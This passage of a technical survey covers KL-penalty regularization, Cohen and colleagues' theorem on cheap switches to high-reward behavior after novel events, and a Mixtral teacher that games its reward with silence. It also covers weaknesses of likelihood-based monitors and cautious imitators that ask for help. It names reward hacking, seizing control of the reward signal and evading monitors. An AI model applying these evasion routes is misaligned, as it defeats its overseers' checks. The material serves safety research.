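The sum, taken over all possible tokens, equals the average of −log m(a|o) over the system's own choices, minus the entropy of those choices. The average is the action-deviation score, with the base model replacing the humans. Because the entropy is subtracted, the sum is zero for an exact copy of the base model.

In the example of the obstacle in the road, suppose that m matches the drivers exactly. A system that always swerves left, with the drivers' usual spread, incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, because it gives up half of their options. The penalty rises to about 9 nats if the system aims straight at the obstacle with the same spread.

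The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training objective as the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the base model. Training often estimates this divergence by summing log q − log m over the tokens of a text, where q is the trained model's probability for a token and m is the base model's. If the base model gives some behavior a probability of δ, making that behavior certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/δ). Ten nats are therefore enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain, and 20 nats are enough for one in 485 million. Because the divergence is an average over possible outputs, 10 nats are also enough to produce a one-in-a-billion behavior about half the time.

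This penalty remains common, but not all leading language models use it. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they all did, and the abstract of the conference version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), repeats the claim, which was out of date by then. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. Removing it can be risky, however. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 prevented this.

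### Close to the model, far from the human

Let p be the distribution of human actions, m the base model, and q the model trained with the penalty. Training the base model makes KL(p‖m) small, and the penalty keeps KL(q‖m) small. But safety depends on KL(q‖p), which can be large even when both of these are small.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with Bernoulli distributions, which describe a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose humans never take some action, the base model gives it a probability of 0.5 percent, and the trained system copies the base model exactly.

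| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Humans from base model, KL(p‖m) | 0.005 nats |
| Trained system from base model, KL(q‖m) | 0 |
| Trained system from humans, KL(q‖p) | Infinite |

The last value is infinite because the system sometimes takes an action that a human never would. So far it does so only once in 200 decisions. But if the action earns a high reward, the system can raise its probability from 0.5 percent to 90 percent with a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from its original behavior.

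The base model's 0.5 percent may be a reasonable estimate. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n opportunities. If humans had declined the action in all 198 observed cases, the rule would give it a probability of 1/200, or 0.5 percent.

### A cheap switch when something new happens

In situations without data, a careful predictor has even less reason to rule anything out. The main theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that no computer can run exactly. Solomonoff induction weights every program that might be generating the humans' actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict well then gain weight.

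Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the measure of reward, and v any level of reward below the best achievable. The theorem says that once E happens, there is a policy that expects more reward than v and whose total divergence from the predictor, from then on, is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The four terms are:

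- K(E) is small if the event is easy to describe, like "the millionth message arrives."
- K(U) is small if the goal is simple, like adding up a stream of rewards.
- K(vξ) is the hardest to interpret. ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and the policy needs the product vξ to know when it has found a good enough plan. Since v can be any level below the best, one can often choose it to make the product a simple number, perhaps giving up some reward.
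- d covers the fixed code for searching through plans and applying Bayes' rule.

(The printed theorem divides this sum by log 2. That gives a looser bound than the proof, which supports Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.)

The proof has four steps:

1. For every program s that might describe the humans, write a second program s′. It acts like s until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns more than v and follows it.
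2. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so s′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No amount of data from before E can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.
4. When E happens, the switching programs therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Whatever the reward-seeking policy then does, the predictor gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself does, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

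This limit covers the rest of the system's lifetime, however long that is. The predictor also learns from what the system does. After a few surprising actions, the switching programs have the best record, so the predictor assigns similar actions higher probability and the penalty fades. A system could even imitate humans without any penalty until E occurs, leaving the whole limit available for the switch.

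### Why more data helps slowly

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, step 2³⁰ is new when it arrives and takes very few symbols to describe, and there are always more such steps ahead. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. But the proof guarantees only that a simple event lies somewhere ahead, and it may be too far off to matter.

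The bound may also be large in practice. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bytes, Δ would be 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats. A lifetime budget of 20 nats is far below that, so the theorem wouldn't show that such a budget fails. But an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5,500 nats after 550,000 tokens.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. The policy is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires harmful actions, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the system is clever enough to find that strategy.

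### Other penalties and other faults

Replacing KL with another distance wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is worse even with a perfect model of humans. Under a limit of 1 percent, the system could move up to 1 percent of its probability to the highest-reward behavior, even if no human would ever choose it. A finite limit on KL divergence rules that out, because the divergence is infinite if the system gives any probability to behavior that has zero probability under the reference model.

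Making the reference model more confident causes a different problem, because the penalty can explode and make training unstable. This happened in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which kept a demonstrator model's average action fixed while reducing the spread of its actions towards zero. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the penalty where the base model is unsure, which improved exploration on addition problems. Safety seems to call for the opposite, since the danger identified by the theorem arises in situations where the model has reason to be unsure.

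Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a limit that applies even when the base model has no errors. If extreme errors in the reward are common enough (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this may not be a problem yet.

The penalty can also preserve the base model's bad behavior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the base model sometimes produces a bad output, moving away from the base model increases the penalty, so developers have to accept a lower penalized reward to make that output rarer.

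### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a small trained layer on top of Mixtral chose the teacher's lines. The reference model was Mixtral itself. A separate classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

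A fixed penalty rate was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but at a higher rate the teacher never learned much. The researchers therefore gave the teacher a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and let it choose how much of the remainder to use on each token. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the teacher had learned too little.

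With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral (0.5). Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect this modest reward many times. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few messages. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used few additional nats. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher followed the same pattern but produced silence less reliably.

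GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and generally preferred the one from the less optimized teacher:

| Less optimized teacher | More optimized teacher | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the teacher had moved further from humans than from Mixtral. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher's divergence from the real data exceeds 10 nats (e¹⁰ is about 22,000), although its divergence from Mixtral doesn't. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted how often such conversations occur. Text collected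 from the web includes transcripts with missing lines, so blank turns may be more common there than among real teachers.

The experiment confirms that a trained system can steer a base model into a simple, uncharacteristic pattern and stay there with only a small penalty for departing from it, but not that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its optimality doesn't explain its simplicity. The teacher didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian predictor. Cohen and colleagues consider both the base model and the training too weak to test the full theory.

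No replication appears to have been published. A discussion page on the forum LessWrong, titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, has a few replies. One reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that rewards extrapolate further than behavior, because we could happily reward a cure for malaria even if we wouldn't have taken some of the steps ourselves. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where a small, well-chosen change fools a classifier. This reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token.

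### What an average per token hides

A divergence budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens allows an average of only 0.08 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same and trained the teacher further. This halved the average allowance per token, yet the share of empty messages rose with the 20-nat budget and stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, so the same total divergence can allow a larger change in behavior. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers consider the total divergence over a text.

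*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) found a similar concentration in models trained to solve math problems. The team compared the trained models' next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in text the trained models had written. The probabilities were nearly the same at more than 83 percent of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98 percent for one trained under tighter constraints. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of an answer. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, while inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers erased it. The training improved the models, so a few large deviations aren't a sign of harm, but they can determine the result while barely affecting the average difference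 from the base model.

The penalty's effect also depends on how training assigns it to tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a token-level penalty counts only each token's own divergence, while a sequence-level penalty also counts the divergence of all later tokens. A sequence-level penalty would discourage a token that leads to a long stretch of strange text. It would do less against the silent teacher, because there is little further divergence to penalize after the first few blank messages.

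By then, o contains a series of blank messages that the teacher itself produced, and m(a|o) is high for another blank message. An action-deviation check that examines only the latest message will accept it. An input-novelty check on the whole transcript is more likely to catch the problem, since few human conversations begin that way.

### Text that is too predictable

Once the teacher stops talking, the transcript becomes very easy to predict. An alarm triggered by low average likelihood would therefore score it as safer than ordinary conversation, just as a density model can assign a higher probability to a foggy image than to a clear one.

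In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) documented this problem with GPT-2, an early language model. They had it continue 5,000 passages using different rules for choosing tokens, then measured the perplexity of the results under GPT-2 itself. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log m(a|o) per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text.

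| Source of text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Passages ending in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Most likely token every time | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which looks for the likeliest passage | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Random draws from the full distribution | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Random draws from the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

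An alarm set at 3 nats per token would catch the incoherent text in the fourth row but miss the loops in the second and third. Holtzman and colleagues found that nearly any phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, so a loop reinforces itself. They suggest that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious.

Part of the effect can be explained without a theory of language. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails. The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.11 nats per flip, more than three standard deviations below the expected 0.33.

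The KL penalty handles some of these cases better than a likelihood alarm. A system that always picks the base model's most likely token has zero entropy, so its penalty for each token is the full −log m(a|o). At 0.41 nats per token, the total is about 80 nats over 200 tokens, four times the silent teacher's larger budget. But inside a loop the most likely token is nearly certain, and the penalty approaches zero. The reference model may also assign too much probability to repetition. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), a language model's predicted next token had appeared in the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the actual next token in human text.

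### Tests with an upper and a lower limit

Researchers who detect machine-written text often treat high likelihood as a sign that a model wrote it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes several detectors that look for high average probability, highly ranked words or low entropy. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) explains that these detectors assume a model's text tends to follow the model's learned probabilities more closely than human text does.

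The difference in perplexity between machine and human text can be too small to be useful. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured 200 samples with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text. The standard deviations were 12.2 and 19.3, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Binoculars, a detector that compares the perplexities computed from two related models, was right only 50.3 percent of the time. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.217, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually ranked the two kinds of text the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would have given 0.783. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume which end of the scale is suspicious.

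A two-sided test compares a text's surprise with its expected value under the model. At each token, the surprise is −log m(a|o), and its expected value is the model's entropy. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that for long texts drawn from a model, the average surprise converges to the average entropy. They call a text under-typical if it is too surprising and over-typical if it is too predictable.

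They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Long texts generated by the model stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT were clearly under-typical. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were over-typical because the model had memorized them. It gave the next token in *Alice* an average probability of about 99 percent, but text sampled from the model would be expected to diverge from Carroll's after about 100 tokens.

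Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) turn the comparison into a test in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*. They attribute a text to a model if its average surprise is within t of the average entropy. They prove that the probability of either kind of error shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that other sources differ enough from the model on this measure. Halving t requires about four times as much text to keep the same guarantee against missing the model's own writing.

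The guarantee is very conservative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and t = 1 nat, the formula requires a text of about 29,000 tokens to limit such misses to 5 percent. Radvand and colleagues report strong results on much shorter texts, but those results come from experiments rather than from the proof.

These tests determine whether a particular model wrote a text, while a monitor for an imitator has to determine whether a human might have written it. The magazine article was under-typical for Llama, so a band centered on the model's entropy would flag ordinary human writing. The monitor's limits should therefore come from the scores of human texts, including texts by people who write predictably. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which neural detectors labeled as machine-written 48 to 76 percent of essays that non-native speakers wrote for English tests, possibly because a smaller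 vocabulary makes writing easier to predict.

Even with well-chosen limits, opposite errors can cancel out. If half of a text is a loop at 0.39 nats per token and the other half is gibberish at 4.64, the average is 2.52, the same as for the human passages. Scoring short windows separately would expose both halves, but short windows vary more, so the limits must be wider to avoid false alarms.

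## A Bayesian imitator that asks when its models of the demonstrator disagree

Reinforcement learning can exploit a base model's uncertainty about what humans would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that responds to such uncertainty by asking for help. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator.

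The imitator starts without recordings of the demonstrator and learns while it works, in a world that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that a learner could attempt its task repeatedly from a fresh start, even after a serious mistake.

### How the rule works

The imitator has a list of candidate models, each of which takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for every action. At each step it does the following:

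1. It weights the candidates by Bayes' rule. A model's weight is its starting weight times the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's past choices, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The imitator's own choices don't count, since they reveal nothing about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, it keeps the first three.
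3. It gives each action a the probability c(a|o) = min p′(a|o), where the minimum runs over the kept models p′ and o is the history.
4. It asks the demonstrator with probability θ = 1 − Σ c(a|o), summed over all actions. If it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action.

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious because it keeps more models, though never more than 1/α of them.

### Left, right and straight

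Suppose that two models remain and that the car can go left, right or straight. The table lists the probabilities in that order.

| Road | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with an obstacle | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Strange | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 80% |
| New only in color | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | 0.5, 0.5, nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

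On the familiar road, the rule works as an action-deviation check, leaving both ordinary swerves available and almost never letting the car go straight. The same calculation works as an input-novelty check on the strange road. The new color would trigger many novelty detectors, but it doesn't change what either model predicts a driver will do, so the imitator acts without asking. Because the rule measures novelty by its effect on the predicted actions, the operator gets far fewer alarms about harmless novelty.

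Averaging the models would lose this information. On the strange road the average is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, almost the same as on the familiar one, and its entropy is one bit on both roads. The average therefore doesn't show whether drivers vary or the models disagree about what drivers do.

Asking also resolves the disagreement. Suppose the two models start with equal weight, α is 0.01, and the demonstrator turns left on three such roads. Each left turn multiplies the ratio of the weights by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after three turns the ratio is 729 to 1. Model 2's weight is then below the cutoff, and the imitator stops asking on these roads.

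In principle, the rule also handles the moved coin in CoinRun. The "get the coin" and "reach the wall" models keep their relative weights during training. When the coin first appears in the wrong place, they predict different actions, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. This works even though the coin is only a few pixels wide, as long as one of the kept models takes account of it.

### Restaurants for three fussy clients

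Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers at random because clients like variety. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. These 12 unknown probabilities, with three possible values each, give 531,441 candidate models. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

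Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Only steps with a request required a decision. About 12,300 requests arrived per run, so the imitator asked about roughly one request in 25.

The paper lists the models' weights after 1,000 steps of one run, which show how cautious this method is. For one possible answer to the second client, the leading model gave a probability of 0.22. The imitator used 0.11, because another model with about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight was still in the set. We calculate from the listed weights that the imitator would still have asked the demonstrator about 63 percent of this client's requests, although it had already seen the demonstrator handle 44 of them.

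The example is also easy, because the list of candidates was built to include the demonstrator and because a computer can check half a million simple models at every step.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, |A| the number of possible actions, and

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The theorem on limited querying concerns θₜ, the probability of asking at step t. It bounds the expected sum of the cubes over an infinite lifetime:

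E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s

Asking must therefore become rare, but it doesn't have to stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound involves cubes because the imitator learns only when it asks. The squared disagreement between models adds up to a finite total over the steps where the demonstrator chooses, and the probability of such a step contributes the third factor of θ.

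The next theorem says that the true model probably stays in the set forever:

P(the true model is kept at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

In the travel agency, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance of ever losing the true model is at most one in 190 million.

As long as the true model is in the set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's probability p(a|o). Asking adds at most θ p(a|o), because the demonstrator then chooses the action. The total probability of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) p(a|o), which is at most double the demonstrator's. If Model 1 is the true one on the strange road, the car turns right with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the demonstrator, and never goes straight.

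The last theorem extends this to whole histories. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps when the demonstrator always acts. Let x be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true model kept throughout. The proof gives

x · exp(−(t²s/x)^(1/3)) ≤ p

and the published theorem solves this for x, with a little slack. So as p approaches zero, x does too. The theorem assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

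### How weak the last bound is

The bound is uninformative unless the inequality excludes x = 1, which requires p to be below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With the travel agency's numbers, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the event's probability under the demonstrator must be below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹). The bound on querying is also uninformative here, since it allows 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions in a run of 32,768 steps.

The large list of candidates is only part of the reason. Even with two equally likely models, three actions, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the event must have a probability below about 10^(−49,000) before the theorem's bound on x falls below 1. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 requires an exponent ten times as large.

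Much of the weakness comes from multiplying by 1 + θ at every step. An imitator that asks 1 percent of the time for 10,000 steps could in theory raise an event's probability by a factor of 1.01^10,000, or more than 10⁴³. That worst case assumes that all the extra probability at every step goes toward the same bad event. The proof must also allow for rare histories in which the imitator asks far more than usual. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible and call for more work on it.

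For events the demonstrator would never cause, however, the result is strong. If p is zero, so is x, and the only remaining risk is that the true model drops out of the set, which has probability at most α/w. For example, some of the agency's clients always want a Michelin star, and the chance that the imitator ever sends one of them to a restaurant without a star is at most one in 190 million. This doesn't help with typical neural networks, because they give every action some positive probability. If all the candidates are such networks, only the weak bound applies.

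### When the true demonstrator is not on the list

All these results assume that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. In theory, the list can include every computer program that runs in linear time, with higher starting weights for shorter programs. But Cohen and colleagues concede that any computational model of a real demonstrator will be somewhat wrong. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough but don't prove it.

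The cutoff α is also hard to set. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown and the paper has no general method for estimating it. Too large an α may exclude the true model, while too small an α makes the imitator keep asking because of implausible models. When α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so giving the true model a tenth of the starting weight makes s about 10,000 times as large. Letting the demonstrator act alone for a while can raise the true model's weight before the imitator takes over, but this takes longer the more closely the candidate models' predictions agree.

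An obvious practical substitute is an ensemble of trained networks. Suppose that ten networks have all learned the misleading rule that a stationary car stays stationary, and each gives "stay stopped" a probability of about 0.95 at a green light. The minimum is then about 0.95, so the car sits at the light and rarely asks. If one of the ten had learned to respond to the light and gave "stay stopped" a probability of 0.02, the minimum would fall to 0.02 and the imitator would nearly always ask. The method needs only one accurate network. But networks trained on the same recordings from different random starts can easily all make the same mistake, and then the guarantee is lost.

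In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues call ensembles a possible step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data. They describe how to approximate the imitator in practice as an open problem.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the imitator, applies the rule to mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue their own goals. Such a model might predict the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would serve its goals. It can't make the imitator take a harmful action that the true model rules out, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that its models give each action. But it can make the imitator ask the demonstrator for help by disagreeing with the other models, perhaps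 while a car is swerving to avoid a crash. The theorems assume that the demonstrator can take over immediately, which is unrealistic in a fast car.

### The cautious imitator as a reference for a KL penalty

Cohen and colleagues propose the cautious imitator as a remedy for the weakness they found in KL penalties. They would replace the base model with c, the minimum over the kept models. Let q be the trained system and p the demonstrator. While the true model is in the set, c(a|o) ≤ p(a|o) for every action, and therefore

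KL(q‖c) ≥ KL(q‖p)

A system that stays within 20 nats of the cautious imitator is then also within 20 nats of the demonstrator.

On the strange road, suppose again that Model 1 is right. Models 1 and 2 each have 49.5 percent of the weight, and a faulty model that gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 has the remaining 1 percent. The table shows the penalty, in nats, for a system that always takes the same action.

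| Action | Penalty from the weighted average | Penalty from the cautious imitator | Divergence from the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Right | 0.70 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Straight | 5.30 | Infinite | Infinite |

A system that uses the weighted average as its reference can drive straight ahead for a penalty of 5.3 nats, entirely because of a model that is almost certainly wrong. Using the cautious imitator as the reference rules this out, but it also makes the penalty too large for the left turn that most drivers would make.

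The overcharge has a simple form. If c̄ is c rescaled to add up to 1, then

KL(q‖c) = KL(q‖c̄) − log(1 − θ)

The KL term on the right depends on the system's actions. The other term, −log(1 − θ), penalizes the system for acting at all where the models disagree, and on the strange road it is 1.61 nats. So the penalty contains both an action-deviation check and a novelty check, which counts only novelty that affects what a demonstrator might do.

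If the models have no action in common, c is zero for every action and the penalty is infinite whatever the system does. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system decline to act and, ideally, ask a human. They expect the restriction to limit performance, and aim for a system that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic. They haven't tested the proposal, because it depends on an imitator that nobody knows how to build at scale.

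### The same minimum over several language models

A closely related method already runs on real models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several generative models when some of them may be malicious. In the strictest version, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(lowest probability any model gives the answer) / (average probability over the models)

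If the algorithm rejects the answer, it abstains. The chance of producing any particular answer is therefore exactly the lowest probability any of the models assigns it, as in Cohen and colleagues' rule. The algorithm only has to score the answer it drew, so it doesn't need to list every possible text.

A looser version assumes that at least s of the k models are safe and replaces the minimum with the average of the s lowest probabilities. It abstains after R failed attempts. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

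They tested the algorithm on three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. A discriminator can't find this kind of secret by inspecting the output, but the models' probabilities expose it. On 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test favored the algorithm because the two sources that hid nothing were the same model, and the source that hid the number gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

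Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers. If two models disagreed by only 1 percent at each token, an imitator that applied Cohen and colleagues' rule token by token would have a 0.7 percent chance of finishing a 500-token answer without asking. Kalai and colleagues suggest that short or tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas, are a better fit.

Here too, consensus gives little protection against weaknesses the models share. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior) in more than k − s of the models to get it past the algorithm, but some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) work on many models at once.

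### Asking when no similar case had the same answer

Another line of work gives up Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

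Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections and sets the right action for each one independently, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the agent has asked about very few of them, and a wrong action carries at most a one-in-20,000 risk of catastrophe. Over a million steps, the agent guesses wrong about half the time, and the small risks add up to leave it about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

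The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent also needs a measure of distance under which an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent then works out what the mentor would probably do. If the mentor has never chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks for help. This is close to the rule in *AutoIntervene*, but it uses the mentor's answers instead of recorded runs.

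As the number of steps T grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking go to zero. How quickly depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps these formulas give:

| Dimensions | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
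|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so in practice the method would need a much more compact description of it. Whether the agent asks depends on the distance measure. The agent may ask about a road that is new only in color if the measure is sensitive to color, and it won't ask about a misplaced coin if the coin barely changes the measured distance.

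In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor when some mistakes are permanent. They still assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. Cohen and colleagues similarly assume that the demonstrator is among the imitator's candidate models.

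Other recent results change what the system does when it is in doubt, or what it has to assume:

- *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers agents with no mentor, which abstain when acting looks too risky.
- Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, take a related Bayesian approach to preventing harm, and list what remains to be solved before it could become a practical guardrail.
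- *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) lets a group of language models act only when a lower bound on their reliability is high enough. It limits the chance of a wrong action and states how much each broken assumption adds to the risk, which Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't do.
- *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) has a learner decide which expert answers are worth buying while it learns to correct them. Its guarantee tolerates a partly wrong model of the answers, but a system that corrects its experts is no longer trying to imitate them.
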